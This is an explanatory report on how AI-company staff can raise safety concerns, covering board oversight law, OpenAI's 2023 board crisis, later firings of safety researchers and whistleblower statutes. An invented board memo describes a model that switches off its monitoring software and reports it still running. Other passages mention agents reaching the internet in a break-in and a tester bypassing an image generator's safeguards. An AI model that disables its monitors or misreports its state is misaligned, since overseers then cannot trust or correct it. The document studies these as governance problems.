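Seventy per cent is a fairly low threshold. A company of 3,000 people could pass with 900 of them afraid to speak. It also matters which employees are afraid. If all 100 people who test models for danger were afraid and the other 2,900 employees weren't, the company would score almost 97%. It would be better to report the testers' results separately, as long as the group is large enough to keep their answers anonymous.

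The question also misses people who aren't afraid but think speaking up is pointless. In the study by Milliken and colleagues, slightly more people kept quiet because they thought speaking up was pointless than because they feared punishment. A second statement could cover these people, such as "If I raised a safety concern, the person making the decision would consider it."

Once outsiders use the benchmark, companies will have a reason to raise the score without changing anything else, and they won't need to falsify answers to do it. If 40% of staff reply and 75% of those agree that they can speak without fear, a company can announce 75%, although only 30% of its staff have said so. It can leave out contractors, or count "neither agree nor disagree" as agreement. A manager can tell a team that a poor score will reflect badly on everyone.

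A company can also obscure a bad result by delaying its release until after a launch, publishing only an average, or changing the question the next year so that nobody can see a decline. Outsiders should therefore ask for the exact wording, how many people received the survey, how many gave each answer, and the previous year's figures. If a company has all of this information but releases only a percentage, it probably chose that percentage selectively.

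## Taking a concern to the board

A board can overrule the chief executive, so a concern that leaders have rejected may still succeed there. But directors depend on those same leaders for most of their information. Executives usually draft the board's agenda, supply the papers and choose which employees present. Outside directors have other jobs and may meet only a few times a year. As with NASA's launch reviews, a warning can be lost without anyone lying. A survey in which half the safety testers say they are afraid to speak might reach directors as a single line about staff morale, or not at all.

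### What the law expects of directors

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are all Delaware companies, so Delaware's courts decide what duties their directors owe them. In the 1996 *Caremark* case, about alleged illegal payments by a healthcare company, the judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them the information they need. The state's Supreme Court later adopted this duty. Directors breach it if they make no real attempt to set up such a system, or if they deliberately ignore the information it provides.

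*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) is a good example of a board without a system for hearing about a serious risk. Contaminated ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries made many people ill and killed three (Atkins and Lockwood, 2019, *Director Independence and Oversight Obligation in Marchand v. Barnhill*). A shareholder sued the directors, alleging that they had never received a report on the company's safety failures. None of the board minutes cited in the case suggested that the directors had discussed food safety, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth (2019). Blue Bell's managers reported to the board on operations but decided for themselves whether to mention safety. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously allowed the case to go ahead. It said the directors' duty "would be a chimera" if they could let managers decide whether to report on a "mission critical" risk, JD Supra reports.

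In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing and the 737 MAX. Shareholders alleged that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, did not discuss safety regularly and had no way to receive employees' safety complaints. The judge let their main claim proceed. Boeing's directors then settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with safety expertise and an ombudsman for employees' concerns.

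A 2023 ruling about McDonald's extended the duty to officers, meaning senior executives. Shareholders had accused the company's head of human resources of ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment. The judge held that officers must also watch for serious problems, usually within their own area, and report them upwards. A head of safety at an AI company who hides an alarming result from the chief executive and the board could therefore be personally liable. The judge later dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors because they had responded when they learned of the problem.

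### What a written warning changes

Shareholders rarely win these cases. According to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), *Marchand* didn't change the *Caremark* judge's view that this is "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win. The Blue Bell and Boeing rulings let the claims continue but didn't find the directors liable. Shareholders have to show bad faith, which Goodwin (2019) describes as directors knowing that they weren't doing their jobs or ignoring red flags.

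A written warning helps because directors who have received a dated memo can't later say that nobody told them. Shareholders can also ask to inspect board minutes and papers before they sue, and if the minutes never mention the memo, they can cite the omission as evidence.

The same record can protect the directors, though. If they read the memo, question the chief executive and decide to launch anyway, a court is very unlikely to punish them, even if they turn out to be wrong. Courts are also more willing to intervene when a company may be breaking the law than when it is taking a business risk. In 2009, for example, a Delaware judge dismissed similar claims against Citigroup's directors over mortgage losses. An employee should therefore explain the danger and also point out any law the company may be breaching, such as a state law on frontier AI. The realistic aim is to make the board discuss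 the problem before the launch. A lawsuit afterwards would compensate the company, and indirectly its shareholders, but not anyone the model had harmed.

### Who can overrule whom

The boards of AI companies differ in who chooses the directors and in how directly they can stop a release.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do about a release |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | Advise, but the chief executive can overrule it |
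| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation | Require safeguards or halt the release |
| Anthropic's board | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and shareholders | Overrule or replace the chief executive |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Choose and remove directors |
| Alphabet's board | Shareholders (the two founders have about half the votes) | Overrule or replace the chief executive |
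| Meta's board | Shareholders (Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes) | Overrule Zuckerberg, who can then replace the directors |

OpenAI has two boards, one for its nonprofit foundation and one for the for-profit company that the foundation controls. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. Fortune (2025) reported that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board but has "full observation rights" at the company's board meetings and access to what that board learns about safety decisions, under an agreement with California's attorney general. The agreement also lets the committee halt a release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024, but in late 2025 its other three members still sat on the company's board as well.

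An OpenAI employee whose warning persuades the Safety Advisory Group but not the chief executive can still take it to the board's Safety and Security Committee. As long as leaders can override the advisory group, the committee is the main check on how they use that power. People have approached OpenAI's oversight bodies directly, for example in a letter of October 2026.

At Anthropic, employees who distrust the executives can write to the board, and those who distrust the board might go to the trustees. The trustees can choose a majority of the directors, and they own no shares in the company, so they don't lose money if a launch is delayed. But replacing directors takes too long to stop a launch next week. The trustees also get most of their information about the models from Anthropic, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' agreement.

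Google and Meta have ordinary boards, with no separate body to protect the public. An employee there has to show why the danger also matters to the company, which is easier for a security flaw than for a small chance of a global catastrophe. At Meta, a director who disagrees with Zuckerberg ultimately has to persuade him, because he is chief executive and chairman and controls most of the shareholder votes.

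### What OpenAI's directors knew in 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back five days later. The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The reasons for the dismissal remained unclear for years. Much of the evidence came out in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose.

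The directors' complaints went back at least a year. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that she learned about the November 2022 launch of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter. She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, said the whole board had expressed extreme concern about the launch, according to *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Zilis is the mother of four of Musk's children and works for one of his companies. The directors also complained that Altman had not been open about owning OpenAI's startup fund, and they saw the release of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign.

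In October 2023 Toner published a paper that implicitly criticised OpenAI's approach to safety. Altman falsely told another director that McCauley wanted Toner off the board, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). McCauley testified that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported.

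Two senior executives gave the board much of its evidence. One was Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints, apparently for Altman himself, about constant panic and changing priorities under his management. She later testified that Altman told people contradictory things and set executives against each other. She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

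The other executive, Sutskever, testified in October 2025 that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. After he spoke to the outside directors, they asked for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and included screenshots, most of them from Murati. He sent it as a disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear".

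A serious weakness of the memo was that Sutskever, by his own admission, had relied on Murati for many of its claims without checking them with the other people involved. He didn't know, for example, whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety board. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain colleagues, but he didn't know whether any of them had. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo himself, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

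### The dismissal and the revolt

On 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, as Field (2026) describes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. The next day they removed Brockman from the board and announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They gave no examples, and OpenAI's staff and investors began to guess at the reasons.

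The directors quickly lost control. According to McCauley, they heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Hundreds of employees posted support for Altman online. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to everyone at the company. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse if Altman didn't return, and Sutskever recalled Toner answering that letting it collapse could be consistent with its mission. That weekend the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever strongly opposed it, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

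Murati was a poor ally for the directors. She had told them that she wouldn't serve as interim chief executive unless they could make the decision look legitimate. Toner thought Murati could have done that herself by telling her team how much her complaints had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Within three days the directors had replaced her with an outsider, Emmett Shear. Murati was the first to sign a letter in which more than 750 employees threatened to move to Microsoft. Sutskever signed too, and later said he was trying to save the company from destruction.

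On 21 November the board agreed to rehire Altman. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined D'Angelo on the new board, which Taylor led (Fortune (2023)). Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new members lacked the safety experience of the old ones.

### The case for Altman

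Altman's defenders can point to the review that the new board commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale, which conducted dozens of interviews and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had acted within its powers, but Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had dismissed him in a hurry, without conducting a full inquiry or letting him answer their concerns. The review also found that the decision resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about product safety or the pace of development.

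Taylor and Summers made a similar argument in The Economist two months later, after Toner and McCauley had criticised OpenAI there (Reuters' *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024)). They said Altman had been "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. They also pointed out that OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had been available for over eight months. Hardly anyone expected it to become so popular, so not telling the board looked much less serious at the time than it does now.

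Even Murati wanted Altman to stay. She testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart" after his dismissal and that the directors had not followed a process people could trust. She called her concerns "completely management related". *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) quotes a stronger remark from Karen Hao's reporting, according to which Murati told staff in 2023 that she wasn't comfortable with Altman leading the company to artificial general intelligence.

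Altman told the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there were times in his life when he had not (OPB, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations*). The jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed his claims without ruling on their merits, Fortune (2026) reported.

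The defenders are right about the process, but the review does less to clear Altman than they suggest. It also found that the old board's public statement, including the line about candour, accurately described the board's reasons. And Toner never claimed that the board acted to slow OpenAI down. She wrote soon after leaving that the decision was about "the board's ability to effectively supervise the company" (Fortune (2023)). Directors who can't trust what the chief executive tells them can't check a model's safety, whether or not they have a particular danger in mind. The new directors' good experience of Altman is weak evidence of how he treated the old ones, especially since the old board had just dismissed him.

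The staff revolt is weak evidence about Altman's honesty. Most employees had not seen the memo. They also owned stakes in the company that could be worth millions if it kept growing, as Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted. They could see hundreds of colleagues supporting Altman, but the directors had not made it known that two of his most senior executives had supplied much of the case against him.

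There is strong evidence that the board often lacked information it should have had, and moderate evidence that Altman misled some of its members. The evidence that he hid a specific danger from them is weak. OpenAI has published only the summary of the review, so outsiders can't compare its conclusions with the interviews and documents.

### Lessons for dissenters and directors

An executive who takes a complaint to the board should separate what they saw from what someone told them. If Murati told Sutskever that lawyers had objected to something, he could have asked her to tell the directors herself, or suggested that the directors ask the lawyers. He didn't need to prove every claim, but he should have marked the ones he hadn't checked.

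Executives should also tell the directors whether they would repeat the complaint in front of staff. They may have good reasons to refuse, but a board that is about to act on their private support needs to know that it could lose that support within days.

If Sutskever was right about Altman, warning him would have given him time to outmanoeuvre the directors. But they could have kept the matter secret for a week while they hired an independent lawyer, secured the documents and interviewed the people named in the memo. Then they could have given Altman a written list of their concerns and a day or two to answer it. He might still have rallied the staff, but the directors would have had something specific to tell them.

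OpenAI's directors also waited until dismissal seemed the only option. After ChatGPT launched, they could have required written notice of every release, a regular meeting with safety staff and a list of the chief executive's financial interests. If Altman had then broken one of these requirements, the directors could have pointed to a clear breach, which would have been much easier than a pattern of behaviour to explain to 750 angry employees.

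### Shane Jones and Microsoft

Most people who write to a board have far less influence than Sutskever. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, tested the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model, in his spare time. In December 2023, he found he could get around its safeguards and produce violent and sexual images. He reported this to Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. When he didn't hear back, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. He did, then wrote to US senators in January.

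On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and made both letters public. CNBC reported that the tool had responded to some ordinary prompts with sexualised images of women and images of teenagers with assault rifles. Jones wanted Microsoft to withdraw the tool until it had better safeguards, or at least to stop rating its Android app as suitable for everyone. He asked the board for an independent review of how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

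Microsoft said it had strong internal channels for such reports and appreciated employees who tested its technology. OpenAI said the technique Jones had shared did not bypass its safety systems. Two days after the letters, CNBC found that Microsoft had started to block some of the prompts he had complained about. The timing suggests that the letters or the press coverage had an effect, but outsiders can't tell whether the board acted.

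His request to the board was a good one. Directors won't debate individual prompts, but they can ask why a manager spent three months reporting the same problem. An employee whose warnings keep going unanswered should tell the board about that as well as the risk.

### A one-page memo

A memo to the board should be short enough for a director to read just before a meeting. The details in this one are invented.

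On 4 May, two members of a testing team might send this memo, with their names and job titles, to the chair of the safety committee and copy it to the company secretary for all directors: "Please delay the launch planned for 14 May until an independent team has repeated the test described below, which would take about three weeks. In 31 of 200 tasks, the new model switched off its monitoring software and reported that the software was still running. The current model did this in 2 of 200. We have read all 33 logs. Customers will have extra safeguards that we didn't use. The head of product expects these to prevent the problem and may be right, but nobody has tested them. We told our manager on 22 April and the chief executive on 27 April. On 29 April the chief executive decided to launch on schedule. Your board paper of 1 May calls the monitoring tests 'satisfactory', and the draft public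 report does not mention this result. Our safety framework requires effective monitoring before launch. Please ask the board's lawyer whether the law does too. Please tell us by 8 May whether the committee has read this memo and what it will do. We would like to show you the logs without executives present."

The memo's request is one the board can decide, and the technical dispute is left to people who can settle it. The memo puts the company's wording beside the test result, so a director can see how they differ without understanding how the model works. Including the head of product's argument makes the memo more credible. The executives will make that argument anyway, and directors who hear it first from them may wonder what else the memo left out.

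The company secretary handles the board's papers and can confirm that every director received the memo, but may work for the executives it criticises. The senders should assume that the chief executive will read it.

### Questions for safety staff

Directors don't have to wait for a memo. They can meet safety staff regularly without executives present, and ask questions such as these:

- What is the most worrying result you have seen since we last met, and was it in our papers?
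- Can you show me your original draft of the report we received?
- Would you launch this model on the planned date? If not, what evidence would change your mind?
- Has anyone asked you to postpone a test, narrow it or leave out a result?
- Which sentence in the company's public statements would you refuse to sign?
- Who on your team disagrees with you, and can I talk to them?
- When did a warning from your team last change a decision?

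Asking for the original draft may be the most useful request, because the director can compare the draft with the board paper line by line. Asking "Do you have any concerns?" is much less useful, since a nervous employee can say no and a director who would rather not know can stop there.

Directors should choose whom to meet, including some junior testers, because a chief executive who picks the participants can leave out the critics. They should also meet testers on a fixed schedule, because if they do so only after a complaint, everybody will know the reason and may guess who complained. Anonymity is almost impossible in a team of six, but asking all six the same questions helps.

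A worried employee can be wrong, so a director who hears something alarming should check it with a second person or an outside auditor and then ask the chief executive for an explanation. The director should ask for the test results rather than repeat the employee's words, which could identify the employee. The director should also have the question, the answer and any deadline for action recorded in the minutes. If the chief executive promises another test before launch, the board can make the launch conditional on seeing the result.

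## Retaliation, legal protection and reporting to authorities

Writing to the board doesn't protect an employee from losing their job. Most Americans work "at will", which means a company can dismiss them without giving a reason, as long as its real reason isn't illegal. At an AI company, a dismissed employee may also lose shares worth far more than their salary, and a foreign researcher may lose the right to stay in the country. Retaliation is usually illegal only if the person made a protected disclosure, meaning a report that the law or a company policy forbids punishing them for. Whether a report qualifies depends on who made it, what it was about and who received it.

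### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had worked on reading models' chains of thought and was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe.

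OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The company told her it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. On 9 October it added that the three had broken "clear policies" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

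OpenAI had reason to worry about leaks. On 1 September, The Information had published an article about a secret technique behind Astra and the concerns it raised. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert, and that it fired them after the arrest of an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that the company reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

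Korbak said OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him. He said he was told only verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never removed it, although she had asked the IT department to do so. She said that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired all three of them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

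On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their own work. They also mention a rumour about a shared board memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them. They write that Korbak had tried to follow the rules during the Hugging Face investigation, but "internal policies were being developed in real time", and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

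They asked OpenAI for three things:

- to keep its promise to let outside auditors work inside the company
- to stop making its models harder to monitor
- to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups

In November, OpenAI announced embedded assessments by outside groups. These partly meet the first request, and are evidence against the researchers' fear that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to shut auditors out.

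Outsiders still can't tell whether the dismissals were fair. OpenAI hasn't publicly identified the information it says the researchers mishandled or the rule it says each of them broke. It may have a stronger case than it can publish, since describing a leaked secret would spread it further. Disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because many people use them for ordinary privacy. They also make it harder for the researchers to prove they shared nothing confidential.

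The evidence of retaliation is weak too. The three worked on sensitive safety problems and lost their jobs soon after an embarrassing investigation, but in their letter they don't identify a particular concern that OpenAI punished them for raising. It would help to know how the company has treated people who were equally careless with information for reasons unrelated to safety, such as closing a deal. If those people only got a warning, OpenAI's explanation would look much worse.

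Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar, wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. According to Constantin, they also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. OpenAI had not mentioned these warnings when it replied to an earlier letter from Casar in August. OpenAI's leaders may not have known about the agents' message board, but if the report is right, some executives had heard that monitoring was too weak to catch something like it.

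### Why unclear rules silence people

Even if the dismissals were justified, they may have frightened people who did nothing wrong. Colleagues know that three people lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, but not exactly what those three did. The safest response is to avoid anything similar, including conversations that OpenAI would want its staff to have.

Suppose a researcher has $2 million in unvested shares and thinks there is a 1% chance of being fired for phoning an outside expert. The call has an expected cost of $20,000 and no personal benefit. If a clear rule reduced that chance to 0.01%, the expected cost would fall to $200. A company can publish such a rule, with examples of what staff may and may not share, without discussing anyone's dismissal.

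When a company fires a critic and says it was for something else, colleagues can't see the evidence, so some will assume it was retaliation and keep quiet about their own concerns. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

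### Agreements not to criticise the company

A company can also silence people after they leave. Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. The agreement also barred people from revealing that it existed, so the public couldn't tell whether former employees who stayed silent had any criticisms.

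Vox revealed the terms in May 2024. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the threat to equity, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that let OpenAI do this. The signature shows that he approved the documents, but not that he had read the relevant clause. Within days OpenAI told former employees that they would keep their equity, and it released most of them from the promise. It did so because of bad publicity rather than a court order. Kokotajlo later signed the Right to Warn letter. Anthropic had used non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements, but didn't tie them to vested equity. In July 2024 it said it was removing them and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

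Meta has used a severance agreement to restrict a former employee's public criticism. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook, published a highly critical memoir, *Careless People*, in March 2025. Meta said the book mixed old claims with false accusations about its executives. Citing the severance agreement she had signed in 2017, the company went to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties to a contract agree to use instead of a court. The day after publication, the arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging remarks while the case continued. The order did not bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller.

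The arbitrator didn't decide whether the book was accurate, and its accuracy may not matter under a non-disparagement clause. Truth is a defence to defamation, but a promise not to criticise usually covers true criticism too. Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. So a former employee may be free to tell lawmakers things that would be risky to repeat in an interview about their book.

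### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who reports something they reasonably believe breaks the law. They can tell a government agency, a manager or a colleague with the authority to fix the problem. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that this law doesn't cover dangers that break no law, or contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models.

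SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, fills part of this gap by making some safety failures breaches of the law. A "large frontier developer" must publish a safety framework and follow it. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports one of these breaches to the government.

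A large frontier developer is one that has used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million. In January 2026 LawAI could publicly identify only OpenAI as meeting both tests, though other developers have probably met them since with newer models.

SB 53 also lets some employees report a danger that breaks no law. These "covered employees" are people "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" (FindLaw). The definition clearly includes someone who tests models for dangerous abilities. It might include a security engineer who guards the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but a court may have to decide. An engineer on another team who finds the same danger probably isn't covered. Late amendments to the bill narrowed who could qualify, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion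 of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025).

The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage. The model also has to contribute in one of three ways:

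- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision
- by evading the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude many things that employees worry about. Harm to users one at a time will rarely count, as with OpenAI's own definition of severe harm. A large cyberattack that a person directs doesn't count either. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, and that State Senator Scott Wiener called this limit a mistake. An OpenAI engineer who saw agents reaching the internet in May could have pointed to the risk of an unsupervised cyberattack. But to claim protection for reporting a danger that broke no law, the engineer would have needed good reason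 to think the damage might exceed $1 billion.

A covered employee can report such a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct it. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that it isn't clear whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority. The list doesn't include journalists or outside safety groups. So even if Korbak and Balesni had warned METR or Redwood about a catastrophic danger, SB 53 wouldn't clearly have protected those conversations, though it could have protected a warning to their managers.

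Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must give the person who reported a monthly update on the investigation and on what the company has done. According to the text of the law on FindLaw, the company must share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom the report accuses. This lets the board learn of warnings that executives might otherwise keep from it.

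Even an anonymous reporter may be easy to identify, though, when only a few people saw the test, and LawAI notes that nothing explicitly stops the company from trying to find out who wrote the report. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but is protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause to believe in the danger. Someone with an honest but poorly supported hunch could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim if the company identified and fired them.

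An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, but must show that their report probably contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. For example, a company that fired a tester for poor work two weeks after a report would want critical performance reviews from before the report. A judge can block the punishment while the case continues, and must consider whether the punishment would frighten the tester's colleagues. These rules are generous to employees, but the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for a company with $500 million in revenue. By contrast, the National Law Review notes that failing to publish required documents or report incidents can cost up to $1 million per violation.

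It is less clear what the Attorney General will do with a warning about a danger that breaks no law, because SB 53 does not clearly empower the office to intervene in such cases. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* (Public.Law), the office must publish anonymised information about staff reports every year from January 2027. Covered employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests.

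### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section like SB 53's. Staff in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which is broader than California's protection in some ways. It covers former employees and contractors as well as current staff. They can report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, with no threshold of 50 deaths, even if the company has broken no law. But before going to a public body, they must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer, except in cases such as imminent danger.

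Illinois's SB 315, which requires safety frameworks and outside audits, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Since 2025, the state's general Whistleblower Act has protected employees' good-faith reports to a manager or government agency about a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to the public. An engineer in Chicago may therefore have better protection for reporting a grave but lawful risk than a colleague in San Francisco who isn't a covered employee.

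In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might face retaliation over someone's report. People can report inside the company or to an authority such as the EU's AI Office, which runs an anonymous online channel. Unlike SB 53, the directive also explicitly lets them go public if the authorities don't act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

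The EU Whistleblower Directive covers breaches of EU law rather than dangers in general. However, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a grave risk may be a breach. It is less clear how this applies to a model that a company only tests in-house, because the Act exempts some pre-release research and development. An employee in California can send a report to the AI Office, but probably can't count on European law to get their job back if they are fired for it.

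### The federal bill

No federal law specifically protects people who report AI dangers. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers government employees, while most private-sector protections apply only to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect current and former staff who report a breach of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager, and a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. The bill would also stop companies from using advance agreements to force these disputes into arbitration. Luskin reads the bill as covering independent contractors too (*What the AI Whistleblower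 Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*), whereas Sayidali and colleagues describe this coverage as an improvement in a later version.

The bill went to a Senate committee on the day Grassley introduced it and was still there in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A broader draft law, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections. Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so employees can't yet rely on any of these proposals. Even the Grassley bill might not have helped the three OpenAI researchers, because METR and Redwood are not government bodies.

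### Four concerns and who may receive them

The table shows how California law applies to an employee of a large frontier developer. In every case the employee needs reasonable cause to believe what they report.

| Concern | Who has protection | Protected recipients | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company hid a serious incident that the law required it to report | Any employee | A manager, a colleague who can investigate, or a government agency | Contractors have no clear protection |
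| It launched a model without a safeguard that its published framework requires | Any employee | A manager, a colleague who can investigate, or a government agency | The company may weaken the framework before the launch |
| A model might escape and do enormous damage, but no rule forbids the work | Covered employees | A manager, a covered colleague with authority to act, the Attorney General or a federal authority | Other staff, and harms below the threshold |
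| A public report calls the risk of catastrophe low, although tests found otherwise | Any employee | A manager, a colleague who can investigate, or a government agency | Misleading claims about other harms may be legal |

An employee worried about a danger that is not itself illegal should therefore check whether the company has also broken its framework or misdescribed the risk. If the company in the invented board memo launched its model despite the failed monitoring tests, its testers could report a breach of the law, because the framework requires effective monitoring. If the published report left out the failed tests, they might be able to report a misleading statement too. They would not have to show that the model could kill 50 people to make either report.

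At publicly traded companies such as Alphabet and Meta, the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report suspected securities fraud to a manager, a federal agency or a member of Congress. A false claim about safety might count as securities fraud if it would matter to shareholders. The Dodd-Frank Act offers larger remedies, but only to people who have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, so telling only a manager isn't enough.

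No row in the table includes a journalist. An employee may still decide that the public needs to know, but they should first understand that they could lose their job and be sued.

### Trade secrets and when to see a lawyer

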